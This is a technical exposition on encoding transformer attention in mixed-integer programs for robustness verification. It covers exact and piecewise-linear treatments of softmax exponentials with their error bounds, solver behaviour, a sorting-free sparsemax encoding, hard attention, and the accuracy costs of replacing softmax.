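Linear and quadratic constraints can express every step of an attention block with ReLUs except the exponentials in softmax. A verifier can pass those exponentials to a solver that accepts nonlinear functions, which makes the problem a mixed-integer nonlinear program (MINLP). It can also replace them with line segments, which keeps the problem in a form that more solvers accept. How to interpret the result then depends on where the segments lie relative to the true curve.

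### Why products and integer variables are not enough

The simplest softmax has two scores, $s$ and 0. The first token's weight is $a=e^s/(e^s+1)$, which rearranges to $e^s=a/(1-a)$. With one more quadratic constraint, an exact encoding of this weight would therefore also encode the exponential exactly.

Suppose an MIQCP did this for every $s$ in some interval. If its integer variables have finite ranges, they allow finitely many combinations, and each combination leaves polynomial equations and inequalities in real variables. By a theorem of Tarski, eliminating the auxiliary variables leaves finitely many systems of the same kind in $s$ and $e^s$ alone. On some shorter interval, the exponential would then satisfy an equation

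$$p_0(s)+p_1(s)\,e^{s}+\dots+p_n(s)\,e^{ns}=0,$$

where the $p_k$ are polynomials and $p_n$ is not zero everywhere. The left side is an analytic function, so if it vanishes on an interval, it vanishes for all real $s$. Dividing by $e^{ns}$ and letting $s$ grow makes every term except $p_n(s)$ tend to zero, so $p_n(s)$ would have to tend to zero as well, which no nonzero polynomial does.

Unbounded integers don't help either. Each combination of integer values could match the curve at only finitely many points, and there are only countably many combinations, so together they can't cover the uncountably many points in an interval.

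### Each weight depends on every score

A ReLU has a single input, so a verifier can encode a layer one unit at a time. Softmax can't be separated this way, because changing one score changes every weight. For example, scores of 1, 0 and 0 give weights of 0.576, 0.212 and 0.212. Raising only the third score to 1 changes the weights to 0.422, 0.155 and 0.422. A small increase in $s_j$ raises $a_j$ at the rate $a_j(1-a_j)$ and lowers every other weight $a_i$ at the rate $a_ia_j$. With two or more tokens these rates are never zero, so the range of one weight depends on the ranges of all the scores in its row.

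Ataei gives that range in closed form. If each score $s_l$ lies between $s_l^{\mathrm{lo}}$ and $s_l^{\mathrm{hi}}$, the smallest weight of token $j$ occurs when its own score is as low as possible and all the others are as high as possible:

$$a_j^{\mathrm{lo}}=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\ne j}e^{\,s_l^{\mathrm{hi}}-s_j^{\mathrm{lo}}}}.$$

Swapping "lo" and "hi" gives the largest weight. With ten scores between −0.5 and 0.5, each weight can range from 0.039 to 0.232. The ten upper limits add up to 2.32, so the intervals alone allow combinations of weights that softmax cannot produce. Adding the constraint that the weights sum to one removes many of them.

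### Three exact forms

The quotient form follows the definition. For one row of $N$ scores it introduces a variable for each exponential and one for their sum:

$$e_j=\exp(s_j),\qquad E=\sum_{l=1}^{N}e_l,\qquad a_jE=e_j.$$

The exponentials can differ enormously in size. A score of 20 gives $e_j\approx 485$ million, which is awkward for a solver that works with fixed numerical tolerances. Subtracting the same constant from all the scores in a row leaves the weights unchanged, so an encoding can shift each row by a fixed constant that brings its largest scores near zero. Ordinary implementations subtract the row's maximum, but in a mixed-integer program the maximum is a variable, and encoding it would require extra binary variables.

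The reciprocal form divides the numerator and denominator by $e^{s_j}$, so that only score differences remain:

$$a_j\Bigl(1+\sum_{l\neq j}\exp(s_l-s_j)\Bigr)=1.$$

The log-sum-exp form moves the normalization into the exponent and introduces one new variable $\tau$ per row:

$$a_j=\exp(s_j-\tau),\qquad \sum_{j=1}^{N}a_j=1.$$

The second equation forces $\tau$ to equal $\ln\sum_l e^{s_l}$, the log-sum-exp of the scores. No products remain in the normalization.

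| Form | Exponentials per row | Products per row | Exponentials, 10-token head | Products, 10-token head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotient | $N$ | $N$ | 100 | 100 |
| Reciprocal | $N(N-1)$ | $N$ | 900 | 100 |
| Log-sum-exp | $N$ | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The counts favor log-sum-exp but don't measure how tight the bounds are. For two scores between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic on the quotient form divides the largest numerator, 2.72, by the smallest sum, 0.74, and gives an upper bound of 3.69 on a weight. The true maximum is 0.881. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats the $e_j$ in the numerator and the $e_j$ in the sum as unrelated. Interval arithmetic on the reciprocal form gives 0.881 because it reproduces Ataei's formula. An encoding can use the reciprocal form to compute bounds before the search and the log-sum-exp form for the constraints.

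In the log-sum-exp form, the exponent $s_j-\tau$ can have a wider range than the score, up to twice the widest score range in the row. In the example with ten scores, each score has a range of width 1 and each exponent has a range of width 1.78. The relaxation error of an exponential grows roughly with the square of this width, so the looser exponentials offset part of the form's savings in products.

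If the perturbation can change only one of ten tokens, a first-layer head requires 19 exponentials instead of 100. In each of the nine unperturbed tokens' rows, only the perturbed token's score $s$ varies. The other nine exponentials are constants with sum $C$, so the perturbed token's weight is $e^s/(e^s+C)$, and the other tokens share the remainder in fixed proportions. Each of these rows therefore requires one exponential, while the perturbed token's own row requires ten. In the second layer all the scores vary, so the count returns to 100.

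### Line segments and their error

The usual way to fit a curved function into a MILP is to cut its range into segments and join the function's values at the cut points by straight lines. Such a line is a secant. Since the exponential is convex, its secant $\ell$ on an interval $[t_0,t_1]$ lies on or above the curve. By the standard formula for linear interpolation, the error at a point $t$ is

$$\ell(t)-e^t=\tfrac12\,e^{\xi}\,(t-t_0)(t_1-t)$$

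for some $\xi$ in the interval. The product of the two distances is at most a quarter of the squared width $w=t_1-t_0$, so

$$0\le \ell(t)-e^t\le \frac{w^2}{8}\,e^{t_1}.$$

On $[0,1]$, $n$ equal segments have width $1/n$ and the exponential is at most $e$, so the error is at most $e/(8n^2)$. This bound is 0.00105 for 18 segments and 0.00094 for 19, so 19 segments are needed to guarantee an error below 0.001 with this bound.

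Ataei also derives the largest error exactly. With $y=(e^w-1)/w-1$, it is

$$D=e^{t_0}\bigl((1+y)\ln(1+y)-y\bigr).$$

With 18 equal segments, the last one has the largest $D$, about 0.00102, so 19 is the true minimum for equal segments. Using shorter segments where the curve is steeper reduces the number to 15. On wide intervals, the simple bound is much too pessimistic. For the ten-score example in log-sum-exp form, it implies that a single secant overstates a weight by at most 0.091, while the exact formula gives 0.041.

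Equal segments become expensive as the range grows, because the exponential itself becomes large:

| Range | Equal segments for an absolute error below 0.001 | Equal segments for a relative error below 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 19 | 12 |
| 0 to 2 | 61 | 23 |
| 0 to 5 | 682 | 56 |
| 0 to 10 | 16,594 | 112 |

The second column uses the bound above. The third column matters more for softmax because normalization divides each exponential by a sum of exponentials, so an error of 0.001 in a value of 22,000 has a negligible effect on a weight.

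To encode the segments, a program writes $t$ as a weighted average of the cut points and approximates the exponential by averaging its values at those points with the same weights. Binary variables ensure that only two neighboring cut points have positive weight. Without them, the solver could mix distant cut points and reach any point between the broken line and the secant across the whole range. A simple encoding uses one binary per segment, or 19 for each exponential on $[0,1]$. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) numbers the segments in binary code instead, which takes $\lceil\log_2 19\rceil=5$ binaries. A 10-token head has 100 exponentials, so it needs 500 binaries instead of 1,900. The search may still have to distinguish 19 segments per exponential.

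### From the exponential to the margin

Suppose the approximation replaces $e^{s_j}$ with $(1+\delta_j)e^{s_j}$, where each relative error $\delta_j$ lies between 0 and $\delta$. This has the same effect on the weights as raising each score by $\ln(1+\delta_j)$, which is at most $\delta$. Equal errors would cancel in the normalization, so only differences between the errors affect the weights. Ataei proves that the absolute changes in the weights add up to at most half the difference between the largest and the smallest change in the scores. Since the score changes here all lie between 0 and $\delta$, the total change in the weights is at most $\delta/2$.

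Now let $h_j$ be the amount that token $j$'s value would contribute to the margin if it received all the attention. For a single head followed by a linear classifier, the margin is $\sum_j a_jh_j$ plus terms that do not depend on the weights. Whatever weight some tokens gain, others lose, so the error in the margin is at most

$$\frac{\delta}{4}\,\bigl(\max_j h_j-\min_j h_j\bigr).$$

Two tokens with equal scores come arbitrarily close to this limit as $\delta$ shrinks. If the contributions range from −1 to 1 and $\delta=0.001$, the margin is off by at most 0.0005.

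In a deeper network, later layers can magnify the error, so a precision that seems ample for one softmax can be too coarse for the whole model. The layer normalization in the earlier two-coordinate example has a slope of about 316 at its steepest point, where an error of 0.0005 would become about 0.16.

### Approximations that can be wrong and bounds that can be inconclusive

A MILP that replaces exponentials with secants encodes a slightly different network, so an exact answer for that network may be wrong for the original.

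Consider an input $x$ between 0 and 1 and two tokens with scores $x$ and 0. Let the margin be

$$m(x)=a_1(x)-0.64+|x-0.5|,$$

where two ReLUs supply the absolute value. At $x=0.5$ the true weight is 0.622 and the margin is about −0.018, so the model is not robust. A single secant over $[0,1]$ replaces $e^{0.5}=1.649$ with 1.859 and raises the weight to 0.650. The smallest margin of the approximated network is then about 0.010, and the solver reports a proof of robustness that is false.

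A sound encoding bounds the exponential from above with secants and from below with tangents, instead of replacing it, and lets the solver choose any value in between. Because this is a relaxation, a positive minimum margin proves robustness. With only the tangents at 0 and 1, the lower bound on the weight at $x=0.5$ is 0.6, and the relaxed margin is −0.04. Running the real network at this point gives a margin of −0.018, so the point is a counterexample and settles the query.

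With 0.62 instead of 0.64 in the margin, the true minimum is about 0.002, so the model is robust. The relaxation still allows a margin of −0.02, but the real network's margin at that input is positive, so the result is "unknown". Adding a tangent at 0.5 tightens the relaxation enough to prove robustness.

Both sides of the enclosure are necessary because each exponential appears in the numerator of one weight and in the denominators of all the others. Overestimating every exponential therefore does not overestimate every weight. Only the upper side requires binaries or branching, because the region above a convex curve is convex. On the lower side, the tangents are linear constraints, and Ataei's conic solver represents $a_j\ge e^{t_j}$, with $t_j=s_j-\tau$, exactly.

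An approximation that is not an enclosure can also be used if its error in the margin is at most $\eta$ over the whole neighborhood. An approximate minimum margin above $\eta$ then proves robustness, one below $-\eta$ proves that the network is not robust, and anything in between leaves the query undecided. For a deep network, it is hard to find an $\eta$ that is both valid and small.

How much the slack in the upper bounds matters depends on the values. Suppose a relaxation in log-sum-exp form lets $a_j$ exceed $e^{t_j}$ by $d_j$. Ataei shows that, compared with a genuine softmax of the same exponents, the weighted sum changes by

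$$\sum_j d_j\,(h_j-\bar h),$$

where $\bar h$ is the average of the $h_j$ under the genuine weights. Excess weight lowers the margin only for tokens whose contribution is below average. With $d_j=0.04$ and a contribution 0.5 below average, the loss is 0.02, while the same slack on a token with an average contribution changes nothing. A fixed grid that gives every exponential 19 segments therefore spends many of its binaries on slack that cannot affect the verdict. Branching during the search can concentrate on the exponentials that do.

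### Asymptotic completeness

Li and colleagues designed their encodings for Ising solvers, specialized hardware that searches over large sets of binary variables. They encode piecewise-linear activations exactly. For smooth activations such as the sigmoid, they divide the input range into segments and bound the function on each segment by its smallest and largest values there. The function always lies between these bounds, so a proof based on them is sound.

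They use "asymptotically complete" to mean that the guarantee holds only for strict margins and only in the limit of ever narrower segments. If the true minimum margin is positive, a sufficiently fine staircase proves that it is, but how fine depends on the margin, which is unknown in advance. If the minimum margin is exactly zero, the tie may never be resolved. This is weaker than completeness for ReLU networks. Spatial branching on products has the same limitation, and for programs with exponentials it is an open question whether any algorithm can always decide such ties.

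Staircases also converge slowly, because their error shrinks in proportion to the segment width, while the error of secants shrinks with the square of the width. Bringing the gap between the two staircases for the exponential on $[0,1]$ below 0.001 takes 2,718 equal steps, compared with 19 secants. The binary code reduces this difference to 12 binaries for the staircases and 5 for the secants.

The method does not cover attention. It applies to networks that alternate linear maps with activations acting on each coordinate separately, whereas each softmax output depends on every coordinate in its row. The exponential alone would fit, but attention also multiplies variables to compute scores and mix values, and no layer in these networks does that.

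### Trained transformers as nonlinear programs

Keeping the exponentials in the model avoids having to choose line segments in advance. A global MINLP solver starts by bounding each exponential with tangents and a secant, adds McCormick inequalities for the products, and splits ranges where the relaxation is loose. Halving the range of an exponent cuts the secant error to about a quarter. However, the solver must search over all the curved parts of the model at once.

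Sian Hallsworth's master's thesis at TU Delft, *Mixed-Integer Non-linear Formulation for Optimisation over Trained Transformer Models* (2024), took this route for a whole trained transformer, formulating it as a nonconvex MINLP that a solver can optimize to global optimality. The three case studies were an optimal trajectory problem, a verification problem and the optimization of a chemical reactor. Solving took less than three minutes for small transformers, but the formulation quickly became intractable for larger ones. The verification case shows that a global solver can be used without first replacing softmax. The poor scaling gives little reason to expect the same approach to work on a language model, where a single head already contains 10,000 exponentials for a 100-token input without a causal mask.

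The thesis work continued with at least a poster on a MINLP formulation of trained attention mechanisms, accepted for AIChE 2025, a chemical engineering conference. Yorke-Smith's *News Archive* records the acceptance and lists the thesis among the projects supervised at Delft.

Other work that embeds transformers in optimization problems gives weaker guarantees. In *Successive Convex Optimization for Transformer Encoder Model Predictive Control*, Chen and Cannon (2026) used a small transformer to predict the water level in a system of two connected tanks and optimized the pump's input over the next 20 time steps. They removed layer normalization and wrote each attention score as a difference of two convex functions. For softmax, they used the log-sum-exp form to derive convex bounds that are exact at the current solution. Their algorithm solves a convex problem, recomputes the bounds at the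 new solution and repeats.

Under mild assumptions this procedure converges to a local optimum, and every intermediate solution satisfies the constraints. A good feasible solution is often enough to control a pump. A verifier could use the procedure to find counterexamples but not to prove robustness.

*Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks* (Fang and Serra, 2026) recommends ordinary feedforward ReLU networks to users who can choose which network to embed, because these keep the problem a MILP. A verifier can follow this advice only if the developer trains the changed model from the start, as with linearized layer normalization.

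### What solvers and modeling packages do with exponentials

Solvers differ in whether they treat an exponential as a nonlinear function or as a set of line segments. Up to version 10, Gurobi replaced an exponential constraint with a piecewise-linear approximation. Version 11 added the option of handling the constraint during the search, using outer approximation and spatial branching. The same model file can therefore give an approximate answer or a globally optimal one within tolerances, depending on the version and settings. The solver status can be "optimal" in both cases, so anyone claiming exact verification should state how the solver treated the exponentials.

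Modeling packages translate trained networks into constraints, but their support for softmax is uneven. *MathOptAI.jl* (Dowson, Parker and Bent, 2025) presents such a package for the modeling language JuMP and compares it with four others. MathOptAI.jl, OMLT and PySCIPOpt-ML all support softmax layers, with PySCIPOpt-ML relying on the solver SCIP's ability to optimize nonlinear problems globally. Gurobi's machine learning package lacks softmax and other smooth layers. Of the five packages, only MathOptAI.jl supports layer normalization and GELU, which a standard transformer block may contain.

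Passing softmax to a solver takes little effort. The example on the page for JuMP's *MathOptAI.jl* embeds an image classifier with 784 inputs, 32 sigmoid units and ten softmax outputs in a few lines of code. What the solver can prove afterwards depends on which of three formulations the user selects:

- The full-space formulation gives every intermediate result its own variable, so each nonlinear constraint is short but a deep network produces a great many of them.
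- The reduced-space formulation substitutes the layers into one another, which saves variables but creates very long nonlinear expressions.
- The gray-box formulation hides the network from the solver, which can only request its values and derivatives at chosen inputs.

Dowson and colleagues report that the gray-box formulation handles networks with hundreds of millions of parameters, partly because a GPU can evaluate them. Global solvers cannot use this formulation because values and derivatives at individual points do not bound the function between those points. It is therefore suitable for finding counterexamples in large transformers, but proving robustness requires one of the two formulations that expose the exponentials and products to the solver.

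## Replacing softmax with sparsemax: an encoding without exponentials

A developer who has not yet trained the model can avoid exponentials by replacing softmax with another normalization, such as sparsemax, which Martins and Astudillo introduced in *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016). Like softmax, sparsemax turns scores into nonnegative weights that sum to one, but it is piecewise linear, so linear constraints and binary variables can express it exactly, as they do a ReLU.

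### Sparsemax as a projection

Let $u$ be one row of $N$ attention scores and $p$ the corresponding weights. Sparsemax returns the point closest to $u$ among all vectors of nonnegative weights that sum to one:

$$\mathrm{sparsemax}(u)=\arg\min_{p}\ \|p-u\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad p_i\ge 0,\ \ \sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i=1.$$

For three tokens, the allowed weight vectors form a triangle. The point closest to the score vector often lies on an edge or at a corner, where one or two weights are exactly zero. Softmax weights can be tiny but are always positive.

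The solution has a simple form. Sparsemax subtracts the same threshold $\tau$ from every score and replaces negative results with zero:

$$p_i=\max(u_i-\tau,\,0).$$

The tokens with positive weight form the support. If the support contains $k$ tokens, their weights sum to one only if $\tau$ equals the sum of their scores minus 1, divided by $k$. To find the support, Martins and Astudillo sort the scores so that $\hat u_1\ge\dots\ge\hat u_N$ and use a test equivalent to the sign of

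$$\rho_k=1+k\,\hat u_k-\sum_{j\le k}\hat u_j.$$

Dividing $\rho_k$ by $k$ gives the weight the $k$-th token would receive if the support consisted of the $k$ highest-scoring tokens. The support size is the largest $k$ for which $\rho_k$ is positive. The calculation for scores of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.9 is as follows.

| $k$ | Sorted score | Sum so far | $\rho_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
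| 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | −0.9 | −0.2 | −1.5 |

The support size is 2, the threshold is $(0.7-1)/2=-0.15$, and the weights are 0.65, 0.35 and 0. Softmax would give about 0.50, 0.37 and 0.12.

If two tokens have scores $t$ and 0, sparsemax gives the first token a weight of 0 when $t \le -1$, $(t+1)/2$ when $-1 < t < 1$, and 1 when $t \ge 1$. With softmax, the weight follows a smooth S-shaped curve instead of these three straight pieces.

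The two functions also differ in how strongly they respond to score changes. Under sparsemax with a support of $k$ tokens, raising the score of one token in the support raises its weight at the rate $1-1/k$ and lowers the weight of each of the others at the rate $1/k$. Under softmax, a token's weight never rises faster than a quarter of the increase in its score. If ten tokens have equal scores and one score increases by 0.05, sparsemax raises that token's weight from 0.1 to 0.145, while softmax raises it only to about 0.105. But under sparsemax, a token well outside the support keeps a weight of exactly zero when scores change slightly. Replacing softmax can therefore change a model's robustness as well as how easy it is to verify.

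### Sorting with a permutation matrix

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Verification for Attention Networks using Mixed Integer Programming*, an earlier version of *Are Transformers More Robust?*, translated the sorting algorithm into constraints step by step. For each row of scores, they introduce an $N\times N$ matrix $P$ of binary variables, where $P_{ij}=1$ means that score $j$ takes place $i$ in the sorted list:

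$$\begin{aligned}
\sum_{i=1}^{N}P_{ij}&=1\quad\text{for every }j, & \sum_{j=1}^{N}P_{ij}&=1\quad\text{for every }i,\\
\hat u_i&=\sum_{j=1}^{N}P_{ij}\,u_j, & \hat u_i&>\hat u_{i+1}.
\end{aligned}$$

The first two constraints match scores to places one to one. The third copies the scores into their places, and the fourth requires descending order. The third constraint multiplies $P_{ij}$ by $u_j$, and both are variables, so sorting adds quadratic constraints to those already needed for the attention scores.

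A mixed-integer solver cannot impose the strict inequality in the last constraint because it handles only non-strict ones. Requiring a small gap instead, such as $\hat u_i\ge\hat u_{i+1}+10^{-6}$, would exclude every input at which two scores are equal.

This could produce a false proof. Suppose each token describes a car at one moment, and the model receives no information about a token's position in the sequence. Suppose also that two unperturbed tokens are identical because the car is driving steadily. These tokens have the same key in the first layer, so their scores are equal in every row and at every input in the neighborhood. With the gap, the program has no feasible solution. Liao and colleagues' procedure treats infeasibility as the absence of a counterexample, so it would report the model as robust.

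The weak inequality $\hat u_i\ge\hat u_{i+1}$ avoids this problem. If two scores are equal, several permutations satisfy the constraints, but they all produce the same sorted list and therefore the same weights.

### Finding the support and the threshold

The next step introduces a binary variable $\zeta_k$ for each place in the sorted list. It should be 1 if $\rho_k$ is positive and 0 otherwise, which two big-M constraints express:

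$$\rho_k\le M_k^{+}\,\zeta_k,\qquad -\rho_k\le M_k^{-}\,(1-\zeta_k).$$

A positive $\rho_k$ violates the first constraint unless $\zeta_k=1$, and a negative one violates the second unless $\zeta_k=0$. The 2022 version uses a single constant $M$ for both constraints, and a later version includes two lemmas for setting the constants. Valid values follow from rewriting $\rho_k$ in terms of score differences:

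$$\rho_k=1-\sum_{j<k}(\hat u_j-\hat u_k).$$

Since the scores are in descending order, none of these differences is negative. Hence $\rho_k$ is at most 1, and $M_k^{+}=1$ is valid for every $k$.

For the other constant, let $R$ be the highest upper bound on any score in the row minus the lowest lower bound. Each of the $k-1$ differences in the sum is at most $R$, so $\rho_k\ge 1-(k-1)R$ and $M_k^{-}=\max(0,(k-1)R-1)$ is valid. For ten scores between −0.5 and 0.5, the largest constant needed is 8.

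The support contains only places where $\rho_k$ is strictly positive, but the two constraints allow either value of $\zeta_k$ when $\rho_k=0$. Both values give the same threshold, because the $k$-th score then equals the threshold computed from the scores above it, and including a score equal to the threshold doesn't change the threshold. For example, with scores of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.15, a support of two tokens gives $\tau=(0.7-1)/2=-0.15$ and a support of three gives $\tau=(0.55-1)/3=-0.15$, so the third token's weight is zero in both cases.

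The formula for the threshold divides by the support size, which is now a variable. Multiplying both sides by that size removes the division and leaves one quadratic constraint per row:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}\zeta_k\,(\hat u_k-\tau)=1.$$

The weights are then $p_i=\max(u_i-\tau,0)$, which a program can encode in the same way as a ReLU.

Sorting requires $N^2$ binaries per row, and the support requires another $N$. The lane departure model that Liao and colleagues verified has 10 tokens and 2 heads, so its 20 rows need 2,000 binaries for sorting and 200 for the support. The model also contains 200 maxima for the sparsemax outputs and 80 ReLUs. One binary for each of these would bring the total to 2,480, close to the figure of about 2,500 that they report for the whole program. They also report roughly 4,000 linear constraints and 400 general constraints such as maxima and absolute values.

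Most of the binary variables therefore encode the order of the scores, which is not needed to compute sparsemax. The threshold formula depends only on the support, and ten scores have 1,023 possible supports, compared with 3,628,800 possible orders.

### An encoding without sorting

The program above already contains the equations $p_i=\max(u_i-\tau,0)$, and requiring the weights to sum to one determines $\tau$. As $\tau$ increases, the sum of the terms $\max(u_i-\tau,0)$ falls continuously from arbitrarily large values to zero, and it is strictly decreasing while it is positive. The sum therefore equals 1 at exactly one value of $\tau$, so the permutation matrix and the support indicators are unnecessary.

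A smaller encoding follows from the optimality conditions that Martins and Astudillo use to prove their closed form. For each score, let $\mu_i\ge 0$ be the amount by which it falls short of the threshold, and let $b_i$ be a binary variable that is 1 for tokens in the support:

$$\begin{aligned}
p_i-\mu_i&=u_i-\tau,\\
0\le p_i&\le b_i,\\
0\le\mu_i&\le M_i(1-b_i),\\
\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i&=1.
\end{aligned}$$

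If $b_i=1$, then $\mu_i=0$ and the weight $p_i$ is $u_i-\tau$. If $b_i=0$, the weight is zero and the score $u_i$ cannot exceed the threshold $\tau$. Both cases agree with $p_i=\max(u_i-\tau,0)$, so the encoding is exact. All its constraints are linear, and it uses one binary variable per weight, or 200 for the lane departure model.

The upper bound $p_i\le b_i$ uses the constant 1, which is valid because no weight can exceed one. The constant $M_i$ matters only when token $i$ has zero weight. In that case the other $N-1$ tokens share a total weight of one, so the largest of their weights is at least $1/(N-1)$. This weight belongs to the highest score, so the threshold is at least $1/(N-1)$ below that score. With lower and upper bounds on the scores, a valid constant is

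$$M_i=\max\Bigl(0,\ \max_{j\ne i}u_j^{\mathrm{hi}}-u_i^{\mathrm{lo}}-\frac{1}{N-1}\Bigr).$$

If the second expression inside the outer maximum is negative, token $i$ is always in the support, so the program can fix $b_i=1$. It can fix $b_i=0$ if $u_i$ is always at least 1 below the highest score in the row, because the threshold is never more than 1 below that score.

We can test the encoding on the earlier example by letting each of the three scores vary by up to 0.5. The constants are then 0.2, 0.8 and 1.9, so the first test fixes none of the three binaries, and neither does the second. At the original scores of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.9, the choices of binaries give the following results.

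| Tokens with $b_i=1$ | $\tau$ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | Infeasible: $\mu_2=-0.70$ |
| 2 | −0.80 | Infeasible: $\mu_1=-1.30$ |
| 3 | −1.90 | Infeasible: $\mu_1=-2.40$ |
| 1 and 2 | −0.15 | Feasible: $p=(0.65,\,0.35,\,0)$ |
| 1 and 3 | −0.70 | Infeasible: $\mu_2=-0.90$ |
| 2 and 3 | −0.85 | Infeasible: $\mu_1=-1.35$ |
| 1, 2 and 3 | −0.40 | Infeasible: $p_3=-0.50$ |

If all three binaries are 0, the weights cannot sum to one. The only feasible choice of binaries gives the correct weights, with $\mu_3=0.75$, below its limit of 1.9.

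The relaxation is still loose before the solver branches. If the binary variables can take fractional values, the third token's weight can reach about 0.34 at these scores, although its true value is zero. Setting $b_3=0$ removes this error. The sorting encoding has a similar weakness. If every entry of $P$ is $1/3$, each place in the sorted list holds the average score of about −0.07, and all three tokens appear to be in the support. The threshold then becomes −0.4, and the outputs are 0.9, 0.6 and 0, which sum to 1.5. Requiring the weights to sum to one would exclude this solution.

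The difference in size grows quickly with the number of tokens. The table gives the number of binary variables for one layer with two heads. For the sorting encoding, this includes one for each sparsemax output.

| Tokens | With sorting | Without sorting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,400 | 200 |
| 50 | 260,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 2,040,000 | 20,000 |

The sparsemax encoding is exact and needs 100 binary variables for a 10-token head. Approximating softmax with line segments took 500 for a head of the same size with exponents between 0 and 1, even when the segments were encoded in binary.

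Known orderings can reduce the search further. If $u_i$ is always at least as large as $u_j$, token $j$ can be in the support only if token $i$ is too, and the constraint $b_j\le b_i$ can encode this. When the perturbation affects one token out of ten, only one score varies in each unperturbed token's first-layer row. As this score rises from a very low value, the perturbed token enters the support and the others leave it in ascending order of their scores, so at most 11 of the 1,023 supports can occur in such a row.

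No published transformer verifier appears to use this encoding, but work on optimization algorithms uses closely related ones. *Exact Verification of First-Order Methods via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (Ranjan, Park et al., 2024) calculates how far such an algorithm can be from a solution after a fixed number of steps. It encodes several thresholding and projection steps exactly, including ReLUs and projections onto boxes, and derives the tightest linear relaxations for them. The algorithms it covers do not project onto the set of weights that sum to one.

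*Verification of Sequential Convex Programming for Parametric Non-convex Optimization* (2025) encodes a step that keeps the $k$ entries of largest magnitude and sets the others to zero. It also avoids sorting by using one binary variable per entry and a common threshold. These examples support the approach, but they do not show how quickly a solver using it would verify a sparsemax transformer.

### The products that remain

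Sparsemax replaces only the normalization, so attention still multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values (Somani, 2026, *Towards Verifiable Transformers*). The 10-token example therefore keeps all 1,600 of its products.

The problem is not a MILP because of these products. Even after the solver fixes all the binaries, the attention weights are quadratic in the tokens and the head's output is cubic, so the search still requires spatial branching.

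Replacing softmax with sparsemax also does not remove the hardness that Ataei traces to the product of a varying query and key. Suppose there are two tokens whose values do not depend on the perturbation. Under both softmax and sparsemax, the first token's weight never decreases when its score rises relative to the second's. An input that maximizes this score difference is therefore a worst case for both functions, and the difficulty lies in finding that input.

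Replacing softmax with sparsemax lets an MIQCP represent the entire network exactly, provided the remaining layers are also linear, quadratic or piecewise linear. The user no longer has to choose line segments to approximate the exponentials or check how a particular solver version handles them.

Somani removes the query-key products as well, by replacing attention heads with short programs. Each program selects tokens by identity and position instead of computing scores. For a given prompt, the selection is constant and the rest of the head is linear. In a transformer with about 8,000 parameters, this reduced the verification problem from 66,000 logical assertions per connection to 31,000. The comparison is approximate because the two versions use different sets of connections.

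### Hard attention

Hard attention goes further than sparsemax by giving all the weight to the highest-scoring token. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) distinguishes two versions. If several tokens tie for the highest score, leftmost-hard attention gives all the weight to the first, while average-hard attention divides it equally among them. Sparsemax gives the same result as both whenever the highest score is at least 1 above all the others.

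A mixed-integer program can encode hard attention by marking the chosen token with a binary variable $b_i$ and requiring $u_i\ge u_j-M(1-b_i)$ for every other token $j$, with exactly one binary equal to 1. If ties go to the leftmost token, the encoding also needs strict inequalities to prevent the solver from choosing a later token with the same score. Without them, the encoding is a relaxation, because it permits some outputs with tied scores that the model never produces. Hard attention weights also jump when the highest-scoring token changes, whereas sparsemax weights vary continuously.

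According to the lecture notes, researchers have done little work on verifying transformers. Most existing results on hard attention do not address robustness to small numerical changes in one input of fixed length. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025), for example, shows that verifying hard-attention transformers is EXPSPACE-complete, which places the problem among the hardest solvable with exponential memory. That result concerns the sets of strings that transformers recognize, so it does not determine how hard it is to check robustness around a single input.

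### Accuracy after the exchange

Replacing softmax makes sense only if the new model still performs well. Martins and Astudillo tested sparsemax on a corpus of 570,000 sentence pairs, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. They used recurrent networks with a single attention step, a year before the transformer appeared. Test accuracy was 82.20% with sparsemax, 82.08% with softmax and 80.99% without attention. Softmax was ahead by 0.34 points on the development set, so neither was consistently more accurate.

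The lane departure task allows a direct comparison between small transformers. The model receives one second of driving data, divided into ten time steps with 14 features each, and predicts the direction and time of a lane departure within the next second. Liao and colleagues took the data from drone recordings of highway traffic. The following results are for transformers with linearized layer normalization.

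| Layers | Prediction | Sparsemax | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direction | 98.31% | 97.95% |
| 1 | Time, within 0.1 seconds | 88.46% | 87.56% |
| 2 | Direction | 98.52% | 98.61% |
| 2 | Time, within 0.1 seconds | 91.39% | 91.52% |

Sparsemax is slightly more accurate than softmax with one layer and slightly less accurate with two. Liao and colleagues conclude that better verifiability justifies using piecewise-linear functions, and the accuracy figures for this task support that conclusion.

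Somani trained language models the size of GPT-2 small and found that replacing softmax with sparsemax raised the validation loss from 3.134 to 3.197. This corresponds to an increase of about 6.5% in perplexity, the usual measure of a language model's uncertainty about the next token. Replacing the GELU with a leaky ReLU, a piecewise-linear function that multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero, did not measurably increase the loss. Removing layer normalization after training raised the loss by another 0.009.

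Sparsemax may also be slower than softmax. Martins and Astudillo note that it seems less suited to graphics processors because it has to sort the scores or select the largest ones.

### Which model the proof covers

As with linearized layer normalization, a developer has to train the model with sparsemax from the start. If one of ten tokens has a score of 1 and the others have scores of 0, sparsemax gives that token an attention weight of 1, while softmax gives it 0.23. Weight matrices trained for one function may therefore work poorly with the other.

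A proof for one model also does not carry over to the other, even if all their weight matrices are identical. In the three-token example, suppose the margin is $0.2p_1+0.2p_2-2p_3$. Sparsemax gives the third token zero weight, so the margin is 0.2. If each score can change by up to 0.1, the threshold stays at or above −0.25 and the third score stays at or below −0.8. The third weight therefore remains zero, and the sparsemax model is robust over the entire range. Softmax gives the third token a weight of 0.12, so even without a perturbation the margin is about −0.07 and the softmax model gives a different answer.

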